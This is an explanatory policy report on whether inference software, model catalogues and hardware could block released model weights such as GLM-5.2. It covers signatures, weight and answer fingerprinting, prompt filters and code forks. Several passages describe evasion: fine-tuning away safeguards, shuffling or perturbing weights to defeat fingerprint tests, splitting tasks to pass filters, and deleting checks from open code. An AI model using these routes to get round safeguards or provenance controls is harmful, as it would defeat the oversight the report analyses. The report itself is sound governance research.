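# Inference software and trusted hardware as control points for released AI model weights

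## How released weights are run and what a control point requires

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a computer needs them to calculate the model's outputs. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights unencrypted, so that anyone can download, copy and change them. These are called released weights, or "open weights". The developer cannot recall or patch the copies. Running a copy requires a processor and an inference engine, which is software that loads the weights and computes the model's outputs, such as llama.cpp, vLLM or Ollama. In principle, either the engine or the processor could block a particular model.

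Two events in June 2026 help explain the interest in that idea. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the order as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The government was worried about a reported jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and disabled both models for all its customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and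 *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the models were available worldwide again a day later.

The Chinese company Z.ai gave paying subscribers access to its GLM-5.2 model on 13 June, the day after the shutdown. On 16 June it published the full weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the files (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Graylin and Rosenwasser give only the earlier date and read the release as a reply to Washington. The marketing may well have been one, since Z.ai promises "no regional limits, technical access without borders" in its model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, but the model must have been in preparation for much longer than a day. Willison noted that GLM-5.2 led the released models on a widely used benchmark index and ranked second, behind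 Fable 5, on a web development leaderboard.

If a government had ordered Z.ai to withdraw GLM-5.2 on 17 June, Z.ai could have closed its own service and deleted the files from its download page, but every copy already on someone's disk would have kept working. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between two OpenAI releases. OpenAI restored the previous version of its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found an April 2025 update excessively flattering. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it released the weights and users were downloading the model more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues grant that closing a service makes a model much harder to get.

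Misuse is the main reason for wanting to control model weights after release. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which warned of a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributed the falling cost of such attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a hosted model.) An earlier NCSC assessment had expected most threat groups to use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. The warning only partly supports restricting released weights. The NCSC also pointed to resold access to hosted models, and Martin gives no figure for either. The agency added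 that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that good security practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. The evidence on image models is more direct. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### From a prompt to an answer

*GLM-5.2*, the model's page on the weight-sharing site Hugging Face, includes the sample question "What is the capital of France?" The sample sends the question to localhost, the address of the user's own machine, so no company receives it or knows that anyone asked it. A hosted service would ask for an account key, but in the equivalent example in vLLM's *GLM-5.2*, a guide to running the model, the space for the key contains the word EMPTY.

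The user downloads a folder that consists mostly of weights files of about 5.36 GB each. Willison gives the total size as 1.51 TB, so there must be roughly 280 of these files. A few small text files describe the structure of the network and how to cut text into pieces. The weights are data and contain no program that could check who opens them or for what purpose. A model's folder can also hold program code, and vLLM's command for one version of GLM-5.2 includes an option that lets the engine run such code. A developer could put a check in that code, but it would be on the user's disk, where the user could edit or delete it.

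When the inference engine starts, it reads the description of the network and copies the weights from disk into the memory of the accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, usually graphics processors (GPUs). vLLM's default configuration for GLM-5.2 spreads the weights over eight GPUs. When the question arrives, the engine adds markers that indicate whose turn it is, splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each token with a number. It then directs a long series of matrix multiplications that combine these numbers with the weights to produce a probability for every possible next token. The engine picks one, perhaps "Paris", appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

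Users can run the same weights in several engines. Z.ai's instructions, *GLM-5* (2026), list SGLang, vLLM, Transformers and KTransformers, plus vLLM-Ascend, xLLM and SGLang for Huawei's Ascend chips. These engines are open source, so anyone may read and change the code.

An engine relies on other software to operate the chip. It calls libraries of ready-made routines, which the chip's manufacturer supplies (CUDA for NVIDIA, ROCm for AMD), and the driver, the software through which the operating system uses the chip, passes the work on. Inside the chip, firmware starts the hardware and manages its power and memory, and the circuits carry out the multiplications. The chip receives blocks of numbers and instructions for combining them, without the model's name, and these look much the same for GLM-5.2 as for any other model of similar design.

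| Layer | What it does | Who makes it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights files | Hold the model's numbers | The developer, and anyone who publishes a modified version | Anyone with a copy |
| Inference engine | Loads the weights and computes the outputs | Mostly open-source projects | Anyone who can program |
| Driver | Passes work from the operating system to the chip | The chip's manufacturer | Mainly the manufacturer, though some drivers are partly open source and users choose which version to install |
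| Firmware | Starts the chip and manages its power and memory | The chip's manufacturer | In practice the manufacturer, because recent accelerators reject firmware without its signature |
| Chip | Does the arithmetic | Companies such as NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei | Nobody, once it has left the factory |

Control over the layers shifts from the user to the manufacturer further down the table, but the lower layers also have less information about the model. The most is available in the files and the engine, and the least in the chip.

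### Memory, quantisation and derivatives

Which machines can run a model depends first of all on memory. The sum is short:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, each of which is a single weight. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 1,506 GB, which matches the 1.51 TB download. The model uses only about 40 billion parameters for any one token, but different tokens use different parts of the network, so a fast set-up keeps all 753 billion in memory.

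Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Release* that running the model takes around 20 per cent more memory than the weights alone. Some of this extra memory holds intermediate results that the engine stores for the text so far, and this part grows with the length of the text. They calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, an earlier Meta model whose weights need 810 GB at 16 bits, needs another 123 GB for a text of the maximum length.

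Quantisation reduces the memory needed by storing weights at lower numerical precision. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up 753 GB and fits on a single server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which have 1,128 GB of memory between them. At 16 bits, it would exceed even the 1,440 GB of eight newer B200s, so vLLM's guide says this version needs several machines. Half a byte per parameter would bring the weights down to about 377 GB. NVIDIA's four-bit version is larger, at around 465 GB, because NVIDIA rounded only the parts of the network that hold most of the parameters and left the rest at higher precision. Rounding can reduce quality somewhat, depending on the method and the task.

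These figures matter for control because they determine how many people own a machine that can run the model. Solaiman and colleagues priced an H200 at about $32,000 in 2025, so eight cost about $256,000, excluding the server. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could afford that, and people who cannot buy the hardware can rent it by the hour. Solaiman and colleagues also note that a model with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer. A restriction that depends on supervising large data centres might therefore affect GLM-5.2 but not small models.

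Third parties can quantise released weights without the developer's permission. The model card *GLM 5.2 W4AFP8* describes a version that a third party made from Z.ai's eight-bit release by reducing the precision of much of the network to four bits. This version runs on one generation of NVIDIA chips and carries the same MIT licence as the original. Its maker had tested it with one inference engine. AMD has published a four-bit version for its own hardware.

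Fine-tuning changes a model more deeply. The user continues the training on a fairly small set of new examples, which adjusts the weights and takes far less data and computing power than the original training. People fine-tune models to improve their legal drafting or Portuguese, and also to remove safeguards. A developer can train a model to decline dangerous requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, and Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning will undo them in any model. They count thousands of released text models that have been fine-tuned to remove safeguards. Users can also merge models by combining the weights of two or more.

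A model made from released weights in any of these ways is a derivative. Quantisation, for example, changes nearly every stored number but may leave the model's behaviour almost identical to the original's. A control aimed at "GLM-5.2" therefore has to handle its derivatives as well as the original files.

### The four conditions

A control point is a component that can stop a user from running a model. A component can serve as one only if users cannot avoid it, it can recognise the model and refuse to let it run, and users cannot alter or replace the component.

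Fable 5 met all of them on 12 June. Anthropic controlled the servers that held the weights, and customers had no copy to run elsewhere, so every request had to go to those servers. Each request names the model it is for, so Anthropic could recognise the ones for Fable 5. It refused them with an ordinary error message. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that Willison logged one last successful call to the model and then got a "404", the web's standard code for a missing page. Customers could not alter Anthropic's servers, and companies that passed requests on to Anthropic could not help them either. Vercel, which runs a gateway to many AI models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users. Even an illegal reseller depends on the provider's servers, so it cannot sell access to a model after the provider turns it off.

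The episode also shows that the four conditions determine only whether a given model runs, not who uses it or for what. The order of 12 June was about who the users were, and Anthropic's servers could distinguish Fable 5 from its other models but not a French customer from an American one. Controlling what a model is used for is even harder. Anthropic had put filters around Fable 5, monitored it for attacks and kept customer data for 30 days to investigate them, but still said that probably no provider could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. A control point in the software or hardware running a local copy would start with less information, because nobody at the developer sees the requests.

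Released weights fail the first condition even where most people use them through a host. Willison tried GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to providers, and found nine offering the model. Each provider can cut off its own customers by dropping the model, but a customer whom all nine turned away could still download the weights and rent GPUs to run them.

For someone who does that, the remaining possible control points are the engine and the hardware. The engine could examine the files it handles, but the user can install another engine. The chip is very hard to alter, but it receives arithmetic operations with nothing to identify the model. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the hardware and software in use, tries to combine the two by using the hardware to provide evidence of which software is running.

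### Three kinds of user

Whether a weakness matters depends on who is using the component. Many people install a popular program, pick a model from its menu and never look at the settings. For these users, the Hugging Face page provides a single command, "docker model run" followed by the model's name, which fetches the files and starts an engine. If the program blocked a model, many of them would choose a different model, and some would not find out that an alternative existed. Nobody appears to have measured how many users would respond in these ways.

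Organisations that obey the law are a separate case, because their staff could get round a software check but have reasons not to. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, published by the law firm Greenberg Traurig after the June order, lists steps companies might have to take for models under export control. These include blocking requests from internal tools and autonomous agents, and considering whether foreign employees could reach the model indirectly through company systems. A law-abiding firm will comply even with a rule that has no technical enforcement. A check in the engine or the chip would protect it against mistakes and perhaps give it a record to show an inspector.

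Determined users are those willing to spend time, skill or money to run a model against the rules. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, an essay from a US think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, mentions that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to strip out its safety controls. Determined users range from a student who will spend an evening replacing a program to an intelligence service that can buy its own chips, and a control may stop the student without hindering the intelligence service. For this reason, Casper and colleagues set safeguards against fine-tuning the modest goal of making harmful changes burdensome enough. Controls in engines and chips should likewise be judged by how much effort they add, and for whom.

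The same control can therefore work for one kind of user and fail for another. For example, developers sometimes release weights with a filter, which is a separate program that screens requests and answers. Casper and colleagues consider such filters very valuable but trivial to disable. Both are true, because people who keep the default settings leave the filter on, while a determined user can remove it in minutes.

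However, the three kinds of user are not isolated from one another. A determined user who strips the safeguards from a model can upload the result, and others can then get it with one command and no skill. The attack frameworks in the NCSC's warning spread expertise in the same way, from the people who write them to the people who run them. A check that stops most users when it first appears may therefore stop far fewer once somebody publishes a version without it.

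## What an inference engine could check

If the maintainers of an inference engine decided to block GLM-5.2, they could check the weights files, the prompt or the answer. Users could delete such a check from open-source code, but that matters only if the check can identify GLM-5.2 and its derivatives.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. An engine could hash each weights file before loading it and refuse any file whose hash is on a denylist.

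Much of the necessary code already exists. llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash* documents a separate program that hashes files in GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses for models. The program hashes the weights without the descriptive text stored alongside them, so editing that text doesn't change the result. It can also hash each block of weights individually. The documentation lists its uses as finding faults during development, generating identifiers for databases and confirming that a model's weights are intact. None of these uses involves refusing a model, and users have to run the program themselves.

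Ollama automatically compares hashes when it downloads a model. *Ollama Downloader in Rust (ODIR)*, a developer's page about a personal project, quotes the error shown when they don't match, "digest mismatch, file must be downloaded again". The error is frequent on corporate networks that intercept encrypted traffic. In August 2025 the developer worked around it by writing a small program that downloads files directly from Ollama's servers.

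A hash can show that a file matches an entry on a list, but not who drew up the list. Digital signatures fill that gap. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for signing models in 2025, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works as follows:

1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the files for cutting text into tokens.
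2. The program writes the name and hash of each file into a list, called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the whole manifest with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have.
4. The program saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
5. A recipient uses the matching public key to check the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

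Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on Granite 3.2, a small IBM model. It signs the folder and verifies it successfully, then deletes one configuration file, after which verification fails with a signature mismatch. Red Hat explains that signing each file separately would not be enough, because somebody could combine correctly signed files that don't belong together.

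A valid signature proves where a model came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model is safe. Someone who strips the safeguards from GLM-5.2 can sign the result with their own key, and verification will succeed because the files are exactly what that person published. The format also accepts certificates that publishers issue to themselves. An engine cannot rely on inspecting the files for danger either, because, according to llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, "there are no reliable methods to detect malicious models". The policy advises users to run untrusted models in isolation or, where that is impossible, to compare hashes with a known good value.

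Signatures also can't enforce a denylist, because a user can delete the signature file and load the model unsigned. They can only support an allowlist, where the engine runs models from approved publishers and rejects everything else. An allowlist could suit a company that wants to keep unapproved models off its servers. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures when someone uploads a model, deploys it or builds another model from it, and Red Hat suggests that server clusters could one day admit only verified models.

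### Converting a model from 16 bits to 4

Quantisation causes trouble for denylists and allowlists alike. Imagine that a developer publishes a model at 16 bits per weight and a user converts it to four. In a simple version of the conversion, the program takes a small group of weights, divides the largest by seven to get a step size, and rounds every weight to a whole number of steps. For a group of four weights, with a step of 0.31 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.0443, the result is:

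| Original weight | Stored whole number | Weight the engine recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3 | 0.133 |
| −0.31 | −7 | −0.310 |
| 0.07 | 2 | 0.089 |
| 0.28 | 6 | 0.266 |

The file now contains different data, so its hash is completely different, but the recovered weights are close to the originals. Researchers often measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and around 0 for unrelated lists:

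cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's entries. For the first and last columns of the table, the result is 0.998. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) happens to report the same figure for a real model, Mistral-7B, and a four-bit copy of it. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

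A denylist containing the hashes of the 16-bit files would let the four-bit copy run. Adding the copy's hash would help only until someone converted the model with slightly different settings or changed one weight. An allowlist would block the copy, although the user may only have made an approved model fit into less memory. Somebody would have to approve every such conversion, and Hugging Face already had about 45,000 public GGUF models by March 2025.

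*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a possible way for allowlists to handle converted models. Whoever converts a model would publish a signed record containing the hashes of the original and the copy, the conversion method, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. An engine could then accept the copy if the original was approved and the errors were within set limits. The limits are needed because a conversion can be malicious. Sharif cites research in which 88.7 per cent of attempts to hide harmful behaviour in a quantised model succeeded. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, not an adopted standard, and it expires on 2 October 2026. It would not help denylists, because nobody trying to run a blocked model would attach a record of where it came from.

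### Recognising derivatives from their weights

An engine could measure how similar a model's weights are to those of a blocked model, rather than require an exact match. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA does this by sampling 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each large matrix in the network, or about half a million numbers per matrix. The blocks' positions depend on the matrix's role, layer and size, so samples from a model and its derivative come from the same positions. The program compares the two models on these samples and on three other measurements, such as how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, and combines the results into a probability that the models are related.

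This looks practical for an engine. The program can read GGUF files, needs no GPU and takes about two minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters, including downloading the samples. A compressed fingerprint is about 1.5 MB, and the reference database of 37 original models is 57 MB. But the program is still a separate tool for settling questions of origin, and its makers set the thresholds to avoid false accusations, so it misses some derivatives.

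The simplest way to defeat a direct comparison is to reorder the weights. Each layer of a network contains many interchangeable units, and someone can shuffle them without changing the model's answers. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, found that shuffling removed more than 93 per cent of the similarity that a plain cosine comparison had detected between four well-known models and their derivatives. Their own test is immune to this trick. In its simplest form, it multiplies the matrix that carries data into a layer's units, W_in, by the matrix that carries data out:

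M = W_out W_in

Shuffling the units replaces W_in with P W_in and W_out with W_out Pᵀ, where P is the matrix that describes the shuffle. PᵀP is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged, so the product M stays the same. Training also gives independently made models a similar pattern along the diagonal of M. Thakur and Khoury subtract this shared part and compare what remains:

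R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

In this formula, tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix. The final score is the average cosine similarity of R across layers.

The scores clearly separated related models from unrelated ones. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, scored 0.995 against its official chat version and 0.996 against Vicuna, a chat model made by outside researchers. Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven models that other groups had trained from scratch with the same architecture scored below 0.001. In a separate experiment on small language models, quantised copies scored 0.999 on average and fine-tuned ones 0.980. Models with 70 per cent of their weights deleted still scored at least 0.855.

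A more deliberate attack did better. Thakur and Khoury changed the weights of small test networks specifically to lower the score, and reached the threshold for unrelated models with a loss of 1.5 per cent of the network's performance. Getting reliably below the threshold meant losing 12 per cent. They caution that the result may not carry over to other networks or attacks. Even so, a determined user would probably accept a 1.5 per cent loss.

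This kind of test cannot identify some derivatives. Thakur and Khoury's method can only compare models with the same number of layers and the same internal width. modelDNA found no match for SOLAR, whose makers had extended an existing model from 32 layers to 48. It also could not read the packed weights in one common type of four-bit file. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that tests designed for text models have limited ability to identify models that also handle images and other media.

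Weight comparison can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing model's answers without copying its weights. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment, distilled models scored 0.002. Distillation takes more work than fine-tuning or quantisation, but a company or government could do it.

Merged models can be easier to recognise. Merging usually takes a weighted average of the parents' weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir could work out each parent's share from fingerprints alone. For Monarch-7B, a blend of three models, they recovered shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 its maker had published. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that several fingerprinting methods also detected all three parents of another merged model. An engine's maintainers would still have to decide how large a share of a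 blocked model was too much.

A more basic difficulty is that shared ancestry is weak evidence of danger. Llama 2's chat version and Vicuna have almost the same score, although different groups trained them for different purposes. Thakur and Khoury's score is also symmetrical, so it cannot show which of two models came first. Weight comparison could plausibly block a whole family of models, but it is a poor way to block only the most dangerous member. If the maintainers wanted to block one fine-tuned version because someone had removed its safeguards, the test would probably also flag the original and many of its harmless derivatives.

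### Recognising derivatives from their answers

Other tests ask a model questions and compare its answers with those of the suspected parent. They were designed for hosted models, whose weights an investigator cannot see. An engine has the weights, but these tests could still help with file formats and architectures that weight comparison cannot handle.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions. From 3,000 questions in a public exam-style benchmark, the method selects 40 that the parent model answers wrongly, but confidently and consistently. It favours mistakes that an unrelated model does not make, because an unusual shared mistake suggests common ancestry, while unrelated models often agree on correct answers. The test runs each question on the suspect model four times, with the options in a different order each time, and counts how often the suspect repeats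 the parent's answer. Preparing the questions takes about four and a half minutes for each parent, and testing a suspect takes 38 seconds on a data-centre GPU.

*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's answers change when the prompt contains typing errors. It uses four short coding prompts and four misspelt versions of each, and collects ten answers to every version, including the originals, for a total of 200. A derivative should react to a given misspelling much as its parent does.

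The table compares the published results. Han and colleagues also list REEF, an older method that compares the internal signals of two models, so it needs access to their weights.

| Test | What it examines | Trial | Derivatives detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Weights | 13 derivatives and 107 unrelated pairings | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
| Thakur and Khoury | Weights | 21 related and 24 unrelated pairs of small language models | All | None |
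| REEF, as listed by Han and colleagues | Internal signals | 13 parent models and 149 suspects | 63% | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers | 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs | 88% | 1% |
| Han and colleagues | Answers | The same 13 parents and 149 suspects as REEF | 40% | 1% |

The perfect scores come from small trials. Even with no errors in 107 pairings, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. The percentages for the two answer-based tests are also not directly comparable, because the two teams used different models and Han and colleagues did not test Stemma. Both teams tested an earlier method, ZeroPrint, which detected about a third of derivatives in Han and colleagues' trial and 19 per cent in Zhang and colleagues'. Stemma's advantage is therefore unlikely to come from an easier set of models.

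*Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which introduced ZeroPrint, attributes the general weakness of answer-based tests to the randomness of a model's outputs. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier tests guaranteed no limit on errors and assumed that each model had only one parent. It proposes a procedure that returns a set of likely ancestors at a chosen confidence level. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) also guarantees a limit on false positives. Its test looks for a link between a suspect model's behaviour and the order of the parent's training data, because models retain more traces of the examples they saw late in training. An engine's maintainers could use this test only for parents whose developers had kept that order and were willing to share it.

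A false positive rate of 1 per cent would be a serious problem for a popular engine. Bin Adil and Aamir put the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million in July 2026. Suppose that 1,000 of them held derivatives of a blocked model, and that Stemma worked equally well on all the rest. The test would flag about 880 of the derivatives and about 29,000 unrelated models, so only 3 per cent of the flagged models would be derivatives. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more derivatives. Each model added to the denylist would cause more false alarms.

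These results also assume that nobody is trying to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues point out that their questions come mainly from one public collection, and that someone could train a model to answer those questions differently. They suggest private questions as a defence, but these would be hard to keep secret in an engine because the user's own computer has to put them to the model.

Developers could make a model easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a deliberate pattern in its weights or behaviour, before release. Casper and colleagues report that common modifications, including quantisation and fine-tuning, can make current watermarks undetectable. They also found no mention of watermarks or other provenance methods as a safety measure in the documentation of the ten most downloaded model families released in 2025.

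### Filters on prompts and answers

A filter screens the text without needing to identify the model, so it would work on derivatives and distilled models as well as on the original. It is also the only check discussed here that concerns how people use a model.

llama.cpp's maintainers already recommend something similar for another purpose. Their security policy advises users to screen untrusted input, for example with a model that detects prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document or web page to hijack the model that reads it. This protects the user from other people's text, and the policy leaves it to the user to set up. A filter against misuse would protect other people from the user.

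The proportion of extra memory a filter needs depends on its size relative to the model. A filter that is itself a language model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. This adds only about 2 per cent to the 753 GB that GLM-5.2 takes up at eight bits, but it doubles the memory needed for weights on a personal computer running another 8-billion-parameter model at the same precision as the filter. Many of those computers would no longer have room for both. Quantising the filter to four bits would reduce its weights to about 4 GB. A smaller filter would need even less memory, but would probably make more mistakes.

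The extra computation also depends on the filter's size relative to the main model. The work per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use, so an 8-billion-parameter filter that reads every token once adds about a fifth to the work of GLM-5.2, which uses 40 billion. The same filter would roughly double the computation for a model its own size. The added waiting time would be shorter than these figures suggest, because a filter can read many tokens at once, while the main model has to produce its answer one token at a time.

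Screening answers also adds a delay. If the engine holds back the whole answer until the filter has checked it, the user sees nothing in the meantime. If the engine shows words as they are generated, the filter may flag harmful text only after the user has seen it. Checking a sentence or paragraph at a time is a compromise, but a short passage can seem harmless without the rest of the answer.

Filters will miss some misuse and block some legitimate work. An attacker and the person responsible for fixing a program may send identical requests to find its security holes. Attackers can also divide a task into steps that each look harmless. A filter on the user's own machine would be easier to bypass than Anthropic's filters around Fable 5, because the user could try thousands of phrasings without any company noticing or closing the account.

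### Leaving out a new architecture

An inference engine needs code for each model architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and calculations in the network. Older versions of an engine may be unable to run a model with a new architecture. The engine's maintainers could block such a model by not adding the code for it.

New models already face such waits for ordinary technical reasons. Liquid AI, which releases small models, tells users that they need Ollama 0.17.1-rc0 or later to run its mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* announces that version 0.30 runs more model families, including Liquid AI's LFM series, without extra work by the user. Ollama also lists the architectures for which it can import adapters, small files of fine-tuning changes that users add to an existing model. The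 list includes Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Each of these restrictions exists because the necessary code is missing, and lasts only until someone writes it.

If an inference engine's maintainers deliberately withheld support for a model, they would delay its use only until someone else added the support or users switched to an engine that had it. A developer who wants people to use a model has a reason to contribute the code. Z.ai's instructions for GLM-5.2 name several compatible engines, so a refusal by one project would have had little effect on anyone willing to install another. The delay might matter more to people who depend on a single easy-to-use program.

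The method is also imprecise. It blocks every model with the new design, including harmless ones, and cannot block models whose design the engine already supports. The seven independent models in Thakur and Khoury's comparison show how common shared designs are. Fine-tuned versions also normally keep their parent's architecture, so an engine that can run a model can also run a version without safeguards. A developer who expected a refusal could choose a supported design from the start.

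### Built-in download catalogues

Ollama users can fetch a model from its catalogue by typing the model's name. If the name does not specify a source, Ollama defaults to the "library" section of the company's own server, registry.ollama.ai. If the company removed a model from that section, a command that gives only the model's name would fail for anyone who did not already have the files.

Unlike the other checks, this one would not depend on code on the user's computer. The company could delist a model on its server, and the change would apply immediately to every installed copy of Ollama, without an update. The check would match models by exact name, so nobody would have to compare weights or read prompts. It would miss the same model under another name unless the company examined uploads. The company could do that with hashes and weight comparison on its own machines, where uploaders cannot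 alter the test.

However, Ollama does not require people to use the catalogue. According to Hugging Face's guide, a single command makes Ollama run any public GGUF model on Hugging Face's site. If Hugging Face also removed a model, a user could get the file elsewhere and load it from disk. Ollama's instructions for this are to create a one-line text file, containing the word FROM followed by the file's location, and run two commands. Ollama designed these routes so that people could run their own models.

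Delisting would therefore mostly affect people who choose from the menu. Someone looking for GLM-5.2 by name would probably find the longer command on the first page of search results.

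## Whether a software check survives forking

Suppose an engine's maintainers went further than removing GLM-5.2 from a menu and added a check that refused to load it. The obvious objection is that somebody would publish a version without the check. Such a version is a fork, an independent copy of a software project that other people change and maintain. The project it came from is the upstream project. The objection rests on four premises:

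1. The engine's source code is public.
2. The licence lets anyone change the code and share the result.
3. Removing a check costs little.
4. The changed version runs the model as well as the original.

If all four conditions hold, a determined user can get round the check, and everyone else can download that user's version. The first condition holds for llama.cpp, vLLM and Ollama, whose code is public on GitHub.

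### What the licences allow

llama.cpp and Ollama use the MIT licence, the same one that Z.ai chose for GLM-5.2. Its only condition for copying, changing or selling the software is that copies include the copyright notice and the text of the licence. vLLM uses the Apache licence, version 2.0, which is longer but grants much the same rights. It adds permission to use any patents that contributors hold on their contributions, and it requires people to mark the files they have changed. It gives no right to the project's trademarks, so someone who removed a check from vLLM could publish the result but would be wise to give it another name.

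Neither licence limits what people do with the software or obliges a fork to keep any particular feature. The maintainers could put future versions under stricter terms that prohibited removing the check, but people could still use and change earlier versions. The Apache licence describes its copyright grant as "perpetual" and "irrevocable". The MIT licence doesn't address revocation, but projects that change their licence normally do so only for new versions. In March 2024 the database company Redis announced more restrictive terms for its future releases. Just over a week later the Linux Foundation, an industry body, launched Valkey, a fork of the last freely licensed version, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle.

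The MIT licence also allows closed programs to include open code. LM Studio, a popular desktop program for running models, contains llama.cpp, but its own code is not public. Removing a check from a program like this would be harder, because users have only the machine instructions. But they could easily switch to another program.

### Who controls the upstream projects

Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023 and later founded a company, ggml.ai, to develop it. The company joined Hugging Face on 20 February 2026. According to gihyo.jp's *llama.cpp開発を牽引してきたggml.aiがHugging Faceに合流* (2026), the team continues to maintain llama.cpp as a community-led open-source project, and Hugging Face provides long-term resources.

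Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced on 3 September that NVIDIA had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. If the deal closes, one company will design the most widely used AI chips, own the main site for sharing released weights and employ the core developers of llama.cpp. It could remove a model from the site and add a check to llama.cpp in the same week. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

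Huang, who runs NVIDIA, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models "from every model builder" and to competing chips. The announcement does not mention llama.cpp. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to keep the promise, since people buy chips to run released weights. Even an owner that wanted to block models would control only the official project and its future versions.

vLLM began at the University of California, Berkeley. Several of its core maintainers now work for Inferact, a start-up that launched in January 2026 with $150 million in funding. a16z's *Investing in Inferact*, by the investment firm that led the funding round, counts more than 2,000 contributors to vLLM, over 50 of them core developers, and more than 400,000 GPUs running it at any given moment. These are an investor's figures for its own investment. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Inferact seemed to be planning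 a paid version in which the company would look after the servers, and that it would also keep improving the open-source version. Customers of the paid version could not remove a check from it if Inferact ran the software for them. They could still move to the free version.

Ollama belongs to a start-up of the same name, which also runs the catalogue. It uses llama.cpp for much of its calculation, as do LM Studio and llamafile, a program that Mozilla AI maintains. llama.cpp is therefore an attractive place for a check, because only a small group of maintainers would need to agree to it, and it would reach many users of these other programs as their copies of the code were updated. But the makers of each program could remove the check from their own copy or stay on an earlier version.

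llama.cpp already had 19,283 forks on GitHub on 7 June 2026, according to legost.in's *llama.cpp*, a page that tracks open-source projects. Few of them are likely to be rival engines, because programmers routinely fork a project to propose a change to it and then abandon the fork. Every abandoned fork still contains working code from its last update.

### Removing a check

Any check on the weights has to end in a decision to load the model or to refuse. In open-source code, a competent programmer can find that decision and change it, usually with a small edit. Maintainers could make this harder by spreading the check through many parts of the engine, but that would also make the engine harder for contributors to work on, and someone could still avoid the check by forking the last version released before it was added.

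Only one person has to make the edit, and others can then use the result without knowing how to program. The official llama.cpp site, *llama.app*, offers a one-command installer as well as instructions for building the program from source code. The maker of a fork could offer an equally simple installer.

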